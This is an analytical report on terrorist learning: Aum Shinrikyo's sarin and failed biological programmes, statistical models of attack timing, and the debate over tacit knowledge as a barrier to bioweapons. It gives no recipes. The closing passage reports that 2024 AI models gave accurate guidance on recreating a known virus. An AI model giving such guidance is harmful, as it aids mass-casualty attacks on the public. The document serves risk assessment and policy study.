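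Between September 1994 and January 1995 the cult also attacked individuals with other chemical weapons, mostly the nerve agent VX. Court findings summarized by Japan's Ministry of Justice show that in December 1994 members murdered a man in Osaka whom Asahara had decided was a spy, and that they poisoned two other men, who survived. These findings contradict Bleek, who writes that all these assassination attempts failed.

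The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records newspaper reports in 1994 and 1995 of sarin found at or near Aum's commune, which linked the cult to the Matsumoto attack. Fearing a raid, the leaders disguised and later dismantled their sarin factory and got rid of the sarin they had. When they learned in March 1995 that a raid might be close, Asahara ordered an attack on the Tokyo subway to prevent it, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice. On the morning of 20 March, five members released sarin on trains passing through the government district, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800.

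Danzig and colleagues describe the subway attack as premature and think it would have killed many more people if the group had not thrown away its better material a few months earlier. The cult was probably less capable in March 1995 than in late 1994, but the subway attack was its deadliest because this time it targeted crowded trains. Deaths in its sarin attacks rose to the end, so judging its capability by those deaths alone would be misleading. The attack also failed in its immediate purpose of preventing police raids, which came soon afterward.

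### How many attempts?

The main attempts ran as follows.

| Date | What the cult tried | Result | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1990 | Botulinum toxin at several sites | Nobody fell ill or noticed | Leaders disagreed about the cause |
| 1993 | Anthrax in Tokyo | No known human victims | Dismantled equipment after police came, then tried another method |
| November and December 1993 | Sarin against Ikeda, twice | Both attempts failed | Redesigned its equipment |
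| May 1994 | Sarin against Takimoto | He survived | Planned a larger attack |
| June 1994 | Sarin in Matsumoto | 8 dead, about 140 injured | Continued work on the factory |
| September 1994 to January 1995 | Six attacks on individuals, five with VX | 1 dead, others poisoned | Dismantled the factory and discarded its sarin |
| March 1995 | Sarin on the Tokyo subway | 13 dead, more than 5,800 injured | Police raids and arrests followed |

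The table leaves out the later botulinum attempts, which are hard to date, and a last chemical attack in a shopping area after the raids began.

Sources differ on how many attacks the cult attempted. A glossary published with Bleek's brief lists six biological and twelve chemical attacks. The U.S. National Academies' assessment *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) counts ten chemical attacks and notes that no comprehensive account of the cult's activities exists. Nakagawa explained the difficulty of counting in a letter to Danzig. In 1990 the cult released what it believed to be botulinum toxin some 20 to 40 times. Nakagawa wrote that this could be called 20 to 40 attacks, a single series or, because the material was not toxic, no attack at all. He chose to count repeated attacks on the same target with the same batch of weapons as one, and Danzig and colleagues do the same.

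The number of attempts can be a misleading measure of learning. By the end of 1990, the cult had either a great deal of experience with biological weapons or almost none, depending on whether its forty releases of a useless liquid count as attempts. Its members had practiced releasing liquid but had learned nothing about making a poison.

The casualty figures for Tokyo vary too. *Chronology of Aum Shinrikyo's CBW Activities* (Ballard, Pate and colleagues, 2005) counts 12 dead and just over 1,000 injured, 984 of them with only slight symptoms. The Japanese government's figure of more than 5,800 injured covers everyone who received benefits under a law for the cult's victims. More recent accounts, such as Tokyo Weekender's *On This Day in Japan*, give 14 dead. By any of these counts, about one victim in a hundred or fewer died, which is one reason people disagree about how dangerous the cult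 was.

### Why only one programme improved

The chemical programme had better feedback than the biological one. Chemists could test their product quickly and learn roughly how good it was, so when an attack failed they could look for the fault elsewhere. The biologists never had a fair idea of what they possessed. Danzig and colleagues write that neither they nor the cult's leaders know to this day whether Endo ever had anything dangerous. A biological attack that harmed nobody could have failed at any stage, and if the group had fixed one stage, the next attack would probably have failed too and looked the same.

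Slow work made this worse. Danzig's team offer a rule of thumb that a bomb-maker needs days to make a weapon, a chemist weeks and a biologist months. If this is even roughly right, a group working on biological weapons gets far fewer chances in a year to correct its mistakes.

The scientists in the chemical and biological programmes also differed in training. Tsuchiya was working in the subject he had studied. Endo had trained on viruses, but the cult's biological weapons depended on bacteria, which he seems to have known mostly from theory. Danzig said when the study first came out that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He thought that a properly trained person could do the chemical work by following instructions. Lack of hands-on skill plainly held Endo back, though whether it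 still holds attackers back is much disputed.

The cult might have found better staff among its 10,000 members or outside, but it could not advertise for them. Its leaders chose from a small circle of people they trusted, and about a dozen of them carried out nearly all the important work, including the attacks. This kept the programmes secret, but it also meant that no outside expert could examine a failure and settle disputes about its cause. Endo, for example, blamed the equipment used in his attacks, while others suspected his bacteria. Leaders also exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara.

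Rank in the cult had little to do with competence. Endo owed his high position largely to his religious standing and his talent for raising money. He had proposed the ceremony in which new followers paid thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood, and his programme survived repeated failures. Tsuchiya had little authority. In 1994 he objected to a production method that two less qualified colleagues favoured, but Murai, who by then ran science for the whole cult, reprimanded him and imposed the method anyway. This account comes from Tsuchiya himself, who told the interviewers that his rivals knew nothing about chemistry, but it fits what the interviewers heard about the cult's ranking system in general.

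Bad management also hurt the successful programme. The programme improved despite Asahara's impossible deadlines, and the plan to move from the laboratory to a factory, where management mattered most, failed.

Asahara kept turning to new projects. While the weapons programmes were under way, the cult bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium, sent members to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and tried to manufacture 1,000 automatic rifles. It worked on biological weapons for much of 1990, stopped, and resumed two years later with a different weapon. RAND's researchers found that continuous practice helps groups learn, and Aum kept interrupting its own. But the interruptions alone cannot explain why the biological programme did worse than the chemical one, which was also interrupted.

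Fear of the police caused several of the interruptions. The arrests of 1990, the visit of 1993 and the press reports of early 1995 each led members to dismantle equipment, and in 1995 they also discarded weapons. The police did not know what they had stopped in any of these cases. Danzig and his colleagues call the police strikingly lax but still conclude that the pressure did a lot of damage. It never persuaded Asahara to give up, and the cult's own accidents did not deter its members. Getting away with earlier crimes seems to have made them bolder.

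The chemists may have had an unusually good place to experiment, which would be one difference between the programmes. Australian police found 29 dead animals at the cult's remote farm and concluded that it had tested sarin on sheep there in 1993. But Nakagawa dismissed the story as an internet rumour, Tsuchiya had never heard of it, and a chemist whom Danzig's team consulted found the physical evidence unconvincing.

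### Two lessons from one case

Danzig and Bleek both take the case as a warning. Danzig and colleagues describe a group with bizarre ideas, bad plans and repeated accidents that kept trying until it had a weapon that killed. They think other groups will do the same if they have time. Bleek adds that failed attacks may be a sign of more successful ones to come, so the police should respond firmly to a group's first, lesser crimes. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* goes furthest and suggests that with a little more time or luck the cult could have killed tens of thousands of people.

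Others emphasize how little the cult achieved with its resources. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argues that if a group with so much money and so many dedicated people could not produce a biological weapon able to kill on a large scale, doing so must be considerably harder than many people claimed. *Toxic Terror* (Tucker, 2000) judges that even the subway attack probably killed fewer people than a conventional bombing would have. The four men who bombed London's transport system in 2005 killed 52 people without Aum's billion dollars, factory or chemists. The Islamic State also gives the sceptics some support, since it governed and taxed millions of people for a time but made only crude chemical weapons.

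Both sides are partly right. The warning rests mainly on the chemical programme, which reasonably supports the claim that early failure is weak evidence about whether a group will eventually succeed. Between December 1993 and June 1994, the same people went from failing to kill one man to killing eight. But the biological programme lasted just as long and failed, so persistence cannot explain the difference. Having someone with suitable training and a way to find out what had gone wrong seems much more important, although chemical weapons may also have been easier to make. One group's history is not enough to show how much each of these factors mattered.

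Aum's biological programme failed despite the cult's money and devotion. Bleek thinks that several further obstacles would have stopped it even if it had overcome the first, but also that bungling contributed about as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task. As far as is publicly known, no group with as much money and a suitable expert in charge has tried. The cult's failure is therefore good evidence against the claim that biological terrorism is easy, but weaker evidence for the sceptics' view that a competent group would find it nearly impossible.

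The cult was unusual in having a fortune, obedient followers, legal protection as a religion and police who were slow to suspect it. Few groups today would have all of these advantages, and Danzig's team doubt that anyone could now build a factory as large as Aum's unnoticed. Other unusual features held the cult back, chiefly a leader whom nobody could contradict. These advantages and handicaps are not enough to estimate how well the next group would do.

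Danzig compares the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. To estimate the probability, one would need to know how many groups had tried and failed. Most groups that gave up early left no record, and the world learned about Aum's biological failures only because its chemical attacks succeeded. If the cult had broken up in 1993, few people would have heard of Endo's work, and it would not be counted among the failures.

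*Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how quickly Aum's attack changed official thinking, above all in the United States, where hardly anyone in government had previously heard of the cult. In July 1995 the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator said that a barrier had fallen and more such attacks were likely. Between 1998 and 2001 the American government spent billions of dollars to prepare for chemical and biological terrorism. A minority of scholars objected at the time, including David Rapoport, who thought the idea of a new era of terrorism was badly wrong and wanted more attention paid to ordinary weapons. Some analysts later argued that the focus on Aum had left the country less prepared for the hijackings of September 2001. That is hard to prove, and Reader does not claim that the focus on Aum made those attacks possible, but the episode illustrates the risk of letting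 one spectacular case shape a threat model.

Danzig and his colleagues make a more modest point that holds up better because it needs only this one case. An observer's view of the cult would have depended on which weapons programme they saw and when. Someone who knew only about the uranium project would have thought the cult strange and mostly harmless. Someone who saw only the chemical programme would have thought it skilled and powerful, and someone who saw only the biological programme would have thought it determined but unlikely to succeed. Someone who assessed the biological programme in 1991 would have found it abandoned.

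## How fast groups improve, and whether it is learning

Aum went from a failed assassination to a mass killing in seven months, but one group cannot show how quickly attackers usually improve. Several researchers have tried to measure this by using the dates of thousands of attacks to see whether a group's attacks come closer together as it gains experience. On the whole they do, but the researchers disagree about whether this is because groups learn or only because they grow in size.

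### The progress curve

Both sides use a formula from the study of manufacturing. When workers make the same thing repeatedly, each item tends to take them less time than the one before, and the savings shrink as they go on. The usual formula for this progress curve is

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(1) is the time the first item took, T(n) is the time the nth item took, and b is the learning exponent, which sets how steeply the time falls. If b is 0, the workers never speed up. If b is 0.5, the time falls by about 29% each time the number of items completed doubles, so a job that took 100 hours at first takes 71 hours the second time, 50 the fourth time and 10 the hundredth. If b is 1, the time halves with each doubling. Researchers have fitted such curves to data from factories, software installation and surgical teams.

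A factory's learning curve shows how many working hours each item takes, so hiring a second crew doubles weekly output but barely changes the curve. Outsiders usually know only the date of a terrorist attack, not how many hours the group spent on it. Researchers who study attacks therefore let T(n) stand for the number of days between one attack and the next. That number falls when a group takes on more people, so a group can have a high "learning exponent" without having learned anything.

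### Fatal days in Afghanistan and Iraq

*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011) applied the formula to insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq. The team took the dates of coalition deaths from the public website iCasualties. They defined a "fatal day" as a date on which insurgents killed at least one soldier in a province, and measured the gaps between successive fatal days in each province. They ignored attacks that killed no soldiers, because these happened almost every day and left no gaps to measure.

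In the provinces with enough fatal days to analyse, the gaps generally got shorter. The values of b scattered widely around 0.5, from roughly 0 to more than 1. Provinces with a long first gap also tended to speed up more. For all hostile deaths in Afghanistan, the team summarized this with a straight line:

b = 0.91 × log10 T(1) − 1.25

Here log10 T(1) is the power of ten that equals the first gap in days, which is 2 for a gap of 100 days.

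Suppose insurgents kill a soldier in a quiet province and kill another 100 days later. The line gives b = 0.91 × 2 − 1.25 = 0.57. The progress curve then gives about 67 days for the second gap, 53 for the third and 27 for the tenth. Adding up the first ten gaps puts the eleventh fatal day about 460 days after the first. The same calculation for a shorter and a longer first gap gives these results, in days:

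| First gap | b | Second gap | Third gap | Tenth gap | Thirteenth gap | Fiftieth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 67 | 53 | 27 | 23 | 11 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 150 | 100 | 30 | 23 | 6 |

If the line is right, every province's gap is about 24 days near its thirteenth gap, however long its first one was. After that, the province that started with the longest gap has the shortest gaps.

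To make forecasts, Johnson's team left one province out, fitted the line to the others, and predicted all the later fatal days in the missing province from its first gap alone. The predictions for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah stayed fairly close for years, and the team reports that even its worst forecast had the right order of magnitude. As fatal days accumulated, the real gaps tended to become longer than the predicted ones. The team took this as a sign that the military was getting better at disrupting the insurgents. The longer gaps could as easily mean that the formula fits long campaigns badly.

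### An arms race modelled with coin tosses

Johnson models the conflict as an arms race between the insurgents, called the Red Queen, and the military, called the Blue King. The Red Queen comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where she has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is, and biologists use her name for arms races between species. The insurgents' lead, R, stands for any kind of advantage in tactics, technology or information. The time between fatal days is proportional to 1/R, so fatal days occur more often when the lead is larger.

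The causes of changes in R are too complex to model, so the team treated each change as a coin toss. After each fatal day, R goes up one step for heads and down one step for tails. Each toss adds the same amount to the variance of R, a measure of how far R strays from its starting point, so after n tosses the variance is proportional to n. The typical size of R is therefore proportional to n^0.5, and the typical gap is proportional to n^(−0.5), which is a progress curve with b = 0.5.

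Other values of b reflect how well the military keeps up. If the military never adapts, R grows by one step every time and b is 1. If the military catches up after every step, R and b both stay near 0. If the military pulls ahead, the province becomes peaceful. About half of all coin-toss walks spend most of their time below zero, and the team suggests this is why only about half the provinces (9 of 18 in Iraq) had enough fatal days to yield a curve.

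This theory is ingenious, but it explains less than it seems to. The square root describes the typical lead across many walks, while any single walk wanders up and down, so the theory does not predict a smooth curve in a particular province. It also does not distinguish learning from luck. Johnson and colleagues write that the mathematics is the same whether the insurgents got ahead by clever tactics or by a lucky run of heads, and a lucky run is not learning by RAND's definition. If coin tosses alone can produce a b of 0.5, finding that value is not evidence that anybody learned.

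Johnson was less cautious in Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, where he described the pattern as a learning curve and said that for terrorists too, "practice makes perfect". In the version published in *Science* in July 2011, he and his colleagues made a narrower claim, writing that their theory "bypasses issues such as changes in insurgent membership, technology, learning, or skill set". On that account, the formula describes how fast the violence escalated but not what the insurgents got better at.

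### Objections to the pattern

Part of the relation between b and the first gap could be due to chance. The gaps in a province could vary widely around a typical 24 days without shortening on average. If the first few happened to be very long, a curve fitted to all the gaps would start high and fall, which would look like acceleration. If the first few were very short, the curve would rise and b would be negative. Many such provinces would line up much as Johnson's did, with b at zero where the first gap was typical. On Johnson's line, b is zero when the first gap is 24 days, which is also the gap at which all the curves meet. The method makes this effect more likely because the T(1) used to fit the line is the starting value of each fitted curve, so an error that raises the start also makes the slope steeper.

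Chance alone would produce about as many negative values of b as positive ones, but the actual values centre on 0.5, so the gaps probably did shorten in most of the provinces studied. But the size of b in any one province is unreliable. The forecasts are also less impressive than they look, because if every curve passes through nearly the same point, a forecast for Kandahar mostly describes the average province.

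Critics raised other problems within weeks. The longest list is in *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage about the *Science* version of the study, which concentrated on roadside bombs and similar devices. That version counted about 440 bombings that killed American soldiers in Afghanistan, where insurgents had planted at least 21,000 bombs that went off or that troops found. In Iraq, it counted about 1,200 out of 86,000. The study therefore covered 2% of the known bombs in Afghanistan and 1.4% in Iraq, and it left out attacks on Afghan and Iraqi forces and on civilians.

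Johnson's team looked only at fatal attacks, which has one advantage. If insurgents were already attacking almost daily, more frequent fatal days might mean that a larger share of their attacks succeeded, which would be closer to a measure of skill than the number of attacks is. But fatal days also become more frequent if insurgents make more attempts each day or if more soldiers are within reach. The team has partial evidence against the second explanation, because in Iraq the gaps between fatal days lengthened around the time the United States sent more troops, so more targets did not automatically mean more deaths. It has no similar evidence about the number of attempts.

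Another criticism in the blog post is that the team hardly tested rival explanations. The post's mockery of their use of Wikipedia to list events that might have driven the violence is a little unfair, since their preprint also lists timelines from the BBC and two other sources. The team checked whether the dates of battles, elections, troop surges and similar events followed a progress curve, found that they did not, and concluded that such events were not the main cause. The weakness of this test is that it could not have detected steady growth in the number of insurgents, which would not appear on a list of dated events.

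Another blog post, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, objects that the *Science* paper fits curves but barely tests them on held-out data. The preprint does hold out provinces, but it shows results for only three of them and gives no overall measure of error. In September 2011, Johnson replied in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* that each of the recent critiques had fundamental flaws. The same working paper lists changes in the number of insurgents and cells among the complications that any model of such wars must deal with.

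The formula also fits attackers very different from insurgents. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) applies it to American drone strikes in Pakistan, and its simulated campaign speeds up with a b of 0.5 for the first 50 strikes and slows down with a b of −0.5 over the last 50. The paper set a low bar for accepting a fit, a correlation above 20% within a window of 50 strikes. A government can presumably change the number of strikes from year to year without any change in its drone crews' skill, so a rising pace is poor evidence of rising skill here too.

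### The first attack and the twenty-fifth

Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied groups instead of provinces. The final version of their paper, published in 2012, includes a reply to Johnson's team. From a database of attacks between 1968 and early 2008, they took about 10,000 that they could assign to one of 910 named groups. To compare groups at the same level of experience, they compared all the groups' first attacks with one another, whether they took place in 1970 or 2005, then all the second attacks, and so on.

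The median gap between a group's first and second attacks was 124 days. After the twelfth attack it was 35 days, and after the twenty-fifth it was 21. The gaps clearly tended to shrink, though not after every attack, and the same was true when counting only attacks that killed people. Among groups that reached a twelfth attack, the median time from the first attack to the twelfth was 4.4 years.

If a group's gaps had shrunk smoothly from 124 days to 35, it would have made twelve attacks in under two years. Groups took more than twice as long, probably because a few very long pauses add a lot to the total but hardly affect the median. Aum's repeated stops and starts were not unusual. A threat model that used only the typical gap would greatly underestimate how long campaigns take.

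### How a group can speed up without learning

Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the acceleration to recruitment. They reason that people have to plan and carry out each attack, so the number of members limits how many attacks a group can make. They allow that this limit might be looser for attacks by computer.

A group begins as one cell of, say, five people, which needs about 120 days to prepare an attack. Publicity from the attack brings in five recruits, who form a second cell that also needs 120 days. With two cells working in parallel, the group attacks every 60 days on average, although neither cell has become any faster. The next attack brings in a third cell and the gap falls to 40 days, then to 30 with four cells. By the tenth gap, the group has ten cells and attacks every 12 days.

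If each attack adds the same number of recruits, the number of cells grows in proportion to the number of attacks, k. Each cell still needs the same time to prepare an attack, so the gap between the group's attacks is that time divided by the number of cells, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/k. This is a progress curve with b = 1. If each attack brings in only half a cell's worth of people, the group takes longer to start speeding up, but its curve eventually takes the same form. Clauset and Gleditsch confirmed this by simulating 10,000 groups at each of three recruitment rates, with a random preparation time for every attack. The simulated groups grew exponentially with time, because new members carried out more attacks, which brought in more members.

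They then fitted a curve to the real groups and got b = 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1. They argue that this matches recruitment and leaves a lesser role for learning. If groups had also been learning, each cell would have worked faster over time, and the two effects together would have raised b above 1.

This argument does not rule out learning. Suppose the number of cells grows in proportion to k^a and the time each cell needs for an attack falls in proportion to k^(−c). The time between attacks is then proportional to k^(−(a + c)), so we can estimate only the sum b = a + c from the dates of attacks. A sum of 1 could come entirely from recruitment, or from recruitment that tails off (a = 0.5) together with learning (c = 0.5). Clauset and Gleditsch point out that b falls below 1 if later attacks attract fewer recruits, or if the group puts a growing share of its people into politics and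 welfare work, but learning could make up that shortfall.

The value of 1.0 is also less certain than its small standard error suggests. A b of about 0.5 fits the medians much better and is close to the middle of Johnson's values.

| Attack | Median gap after it | Gap if b were 0.5 | Gap if b were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 124 days | 124 days | 124 days |
| 12th | 35 days | 36 days | 10 days |
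| 25th | 21 days | 25 days | 5 days |

The difference comes partly from how Clauset and Gleditsch fitted the curve. In their model, the gaps at each level of experience vary widely around a centre, which falls with b = 1. The model also excludes gaps shorter than a day, because the database records only dates. As the centre approaches one day, more of the short gaps are excluded, so the median of the remaining gaps stays well above the centre. At the twelfth attack, their fitted numbers put the centre at about 14 days and the median at about 20, still well below the observed 35. The rest of the difference probably arises because the fit gives most weight to the first few attacks, where most of the data lie. Clauset and Gleditsch accept that the fit is slightly off for very experienced groups. Since b is about 0.5 or about 1 depending on the method, an argument against learning that needs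 it to be exactly 1 is fragile.

Clauset and Gleditsch also had independent expert estimates of size for 80 groups, sorted into four brackets from under 100 members to more than 10,000. Larger groups had shorter minimum gaps between deadly attacks. A model using gaps, number of attacks and deaths put 59% of the groups in the right bracket, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common bracket. This supports the labour constraint, but the evidence compares different groups at their largest and does not follow one group as it grows. The experts may also have judged a group's size partly from how often it attacked.

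One of their cases, Al-Qaeda in the Land of Two Rivers, in Iraq, illustrates the point about size. It attacked at a high rate from the start of its record and never went through the slow phase. It had operated under another name before 2004, so it was already large when the count of its attacks began. It was also already experienced, so the case doesn't separate growth from learning either.

Clauset and Gleditsch object that Johnson's "lead" has no stated connection to anything an observer could count, whereas an observer could in principle count insurgents. That is a good reason to prefer their explanation as a working assumption. Some groups did learn, as PIRA did with its mortars, but nobody could have discovered that from the dates of their attacks alone.

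### Survivors

Figures for the twelfth or twenty-fifth attack come only from the small minority of groups that carried out that many. Clauset and Gleditsch report in one passage that 23% of the 910 groups made more than ten attacks, but in another that 87% made ten or fewer, which would leave 13%.

This matters because the median gap between attacks can shrink even when no group speeds up. In a hypothetical set of 100 groups, 60 attack every 200 days, 40 attack every 20 days, and none changes its pace. The slow groups all give up or are imprisoned after five attacks. The median gap is 200 days after the first attack but 20 days after the twelfth, because only the fast groups are left. Anyone who looked only at the medians would conclude that the groups had become ten times faster, though none had learned anything or grown.

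Some of the acceleration in the real data is genuine. Clauset and Gleditsch looked separately at the four groups with the most recorded attacks, which were the Colombian rebels of FARC, the Taliban, the Basque separatists of ETA, and Hamas. The median gap between their first two attacks was 433 days, and the median of their most recent gaps was 4 days. All four were attacking at intervals of ten days or less by their twelfth attack, though it took them a median of 8.5 years to get there. But these are the most active of 910 groups, so they can't show what a typical group does.

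The same caution applies to the differences between kinds of group. Clauset and Gleditsch estimated b at 1.7 for religious groups, about 1 for nationalist and revolutionary ones, and 0.1 for those they call reactionary. By the fitted curves, a typical religious group reached a pace of one attack every five days after about 400 days, a revolutionary group after 1,666 and a nationalist group after 2,103. The comparison used only the 131 most prolific groups, each with at least ten deadly attacks. Seventeen were religious and five reactionary, so a handful of unusual groups could have produced the difference.

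Johnson's provinces have the same problem. If half of them never yield a curve, a b of 0.5 is the pace of escalation only in places where insurgents escalated. The coin-toss theory explains the missing provinces as ones where the military was ahead, but a province could also be missing because it had few insurgents or few foreign soldiers. An estimate for all attackers would have to include the ones that stayed at zero, and nobody has a list of them.

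Failed attacks are missing from the record too. Duck of Minerva's *On The Ecology of Human Insurgency*, a criticism of an earlier paper by Johnson and others, points out that press reports leave out attacks that insurgents planned and dropped, and attempts that failed because of faulty bombs or incompetence. A group that fails nine times and then succeeds three times may appear in the record with only three attacks, close together. It learned before its first recorded attack, so a progress curve cannot show that learning. Aum's early biological attacks, which nobody outside the cult noticed, are an example of this unrecorded experience.

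Improvements in record-keeping can also look like acceleration. The database that Clauset and Gleditsch used covered mainly international attacks until 1997 and domestic ones as well from 1998. A group active in both periods would seem to speed up in 1998 because researchers had begun to count more of its attacks. Clauset and Gleditsch checked for this by dividing the groups by the date of their first attack. Groups that started in 1998 or later, whose attacks were all recorded under the wider rules, had a b of 1.3, and earlier groups had a b of 1.0. The change in the rules therefore did not create the pattern, at least for the newer groups.

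### Deaths per attack

Clauset and Gleditsch found no rise in deaths per attack as groups gained experience, though a rise might be expected if groups were getting better at violence. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, and deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 killed 5.1, with no significant trend in between. Clauset and Gleditsch had also seen a reason to expect deadlier attacks from larger groups, which have more money and more specialists, but they thought the case weak. Large groups kill more people in total because they attack more often. The study concludes that a very deadly attack is as likely to come from a small, inexperienced group as from a large, experienced one.

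That result counts against the idea that experience generally makes attackers more destructive, but it does not show that they fail to learn. Many groups aren't trying to kill as many people as possible. For example, about 84% of ETA's recorded attacks killed nobody. Defenders also learn, so a group whose skill only kept pace with better security would appear not to improve. The average may also hide a minority of groups that did become deadlier.

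Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues (2014), in *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, looked for such a hidden rise. They used a different database, with about 37,000 attacks between 1970 and 2011, and defined a big attack as one that killed at least 21 people. Big attacks were 3.5% of the total and caused half of the deaths. They then examined the smaller attacks each group made between consecutive big attacks, which gave 549 sequences from 68 groups.

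In these sequences, deaths per attack fell slightly at first, then rose from roughly eleven attacks before the next big one. There was no trend in deaths in 291 groups that never made a big attack. The fitted curve dips by only about a third of a death per attack and then returns to where it started. Some groups may have been building up skill, but a group recovering after a big attack, or lying low until the police lose interest, would produce the same shape.

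The study also cannot show how a group reaches its first mass killing, because each sequence begins after the group has already made a big attack. For Aum, the comparable period would be the months between the Matsumoto and subway attacks, if Matsumoto had killed enough people to count as a big attack.

Martens and colleagues found mixed results on timing. When they numbered the attacks in order, the gaps between attacks shortened over the first half of a sequence and then lengthened again. When they used calendar dates, attacks became more frequent just before a big one. Among groups that never made a big attack, the gaps shortened by about a third and then grew until they were longer than at the start. The researchers suggest this may reflect groups falling apart. Clauset and Gleditsch had reported that none of their groups slowed down progressively and that a group's curve tends simply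 to stop. The two findings may be compatible if the slowing is brief, but they suggest that a single exponent describes a group's whole life poorly.

If groups differ so much, it may be more useful to ask which ones will become dangerous than how fast the average one improves. In *Quantifying the future lethality of terror organizations* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2019), Yang, Pah and Uzzi tried to forecast this from a group's early attacks. Groups conceal their resources and abilities, so the researchers inferred these statistically from the attacks. Using only a group's first 10 to 20 attacks, their model explained about 60% as much of the variation in later lethality as the group's complete record would have. They also tested the model on data they had not used to build it.

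A forecast like this can work whether or not groups learn. If a group's early attacks predict its later ones so well, some of the difference between groups probably existed from near the beginning, in their money, their recruits or their founders' skills. The forecast's main limitation is the number of attacks it needs, since most groups never make ten. Aum killed eight people with its fourth sarin attack, before outsiders knew that it had made any biological attacks.

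## Whether hands-on skill remains a barrier

Attack statistics show that most groups never get far, but not what those groups lacked. In the study of biological weapons, the long-standing explanation is that groups fail at complex weapons mainly because nobody can learn the necessary skill from a book. On this view, Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed for lack of practical experience that more reading could not have supplied.

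AI has made it more important to know whether attackers mainly lack hands-on skill or good advice, because written advice is the help a model can most easily give. A model that answers every question still leaves attackers with most of the work if they mainly lack hands-on skill. But if they mainly lack good advice, a safeguard that many people have counted on is already weakening.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

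In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why people fail to put it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. A cook whose recipe reads "bake until done" could say what "done" looks like but has never needed to. Commoncog, a website about expertise, points out that some people also withhold this knowledge on purpose. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Hardly anyone who can ride a bicycle, play the guitar or hit a tennis backhand can explain how they do it. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among other people. Cycling through a foreign city, for example, takes a sense of when drivers will give way, which a visitor can learn only by spending time there.

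Writers on biological weapons use slightly different labels for the three kinds of tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness nonprofit, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) call them weak, somatic and communal. By "communal" they mean a team's coordinated expertise, which is narrower than what Collins means.

Tacit skills vary widely in how long they delay an attacker. Cycling is almost impossible to describe, yet most children learn it quickly. Relational knowledge stops being an obstacle once somebody writes it down, and an AI model may have read many such accounts. Somatic knowledge requires practice, which may take days or years. Collective knowledge is harder to acquire alone because it has to be learned from other people.

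Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argued that debates about bioterrorism often neglected tacit knowledge, but that changes in science, especially in information technology, had partly eroded it. They wrote this eight years before chatbots became popular, so AI added to an erosion that had already begun.

### Instructions that were not enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past programmes, that a lack of know-how holds weapons programmes back. She applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

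One of her main examples is the Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it and sent samples and extensive written protocols to the plant that was to produce it, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant needed five years to succeed. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Even then, fitting the method to the new site took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. The two places belonged to the same state, and the designers wanted the plant to succeed. A terrorist group working from documents has neither advantage. But the plant was meant to supply an army, so a group that would settle for much less may face fewer difficulties.

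Ouagrham-Gormley argues that individuals, teams and organizations each hold part of the know-how. Individuals have skills, some of them unconscious, so an expert may not know which of their habits makes an experiment work. Teams have knowledge that no member fully possesses, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organizations have ways of working that help or hinder both individuals and teams. A single recruit therefore cannot bring all of this know-how with them.

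Ouagrham-Gormley puts as much weight on management as on technique. Making a weapon takes a series of stages that need different specialists, and a fault at one stage can ruin the rest. Somebody has to keep the stages aligned, find out where a fault arose and get specialists to talk to one another. A technology that makes one stage easier may therefore do little for the whole. Her account fits Aum, whose leader promoted people for their devotion and whose scientists could not settle what had gone wrong. It also explains why she favours export controls, since programmes that have to collect equipment from many sources end up with parts that do not work well together and lose time adapting them.

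### The case that most of it can be stated

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025) that the hands-on skill barrier is largely an illusion and that safety tests which rely on it are falsely reassuring.

Brent and McKelvey start from the definition of tacit knowledge, under which a skill that someone has put into words is no longer tacit. They propose breaking "laboratory know-how" into smaller capabilities and asking, for each one, whether a model could give useful guidance in words. They think it could for most of these capabilities, since experts talk about choosing among methods, obtaining materials and working out why something failed.

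Brent and McKelvey then look for people who succeeded without training. Their main case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who bombed Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific education and relied heavily on the internet, yet he completed a long technical project and kept notes meant to teach others. Turner's *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a data scientist at the University of Virginia, stresses that Breivik had to choose between alternatives and deal with repeated unexpected problems, not just follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey argue that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

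Researchers asked three AI models from 2024 how to recreate a known virus and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already help a motivated user.

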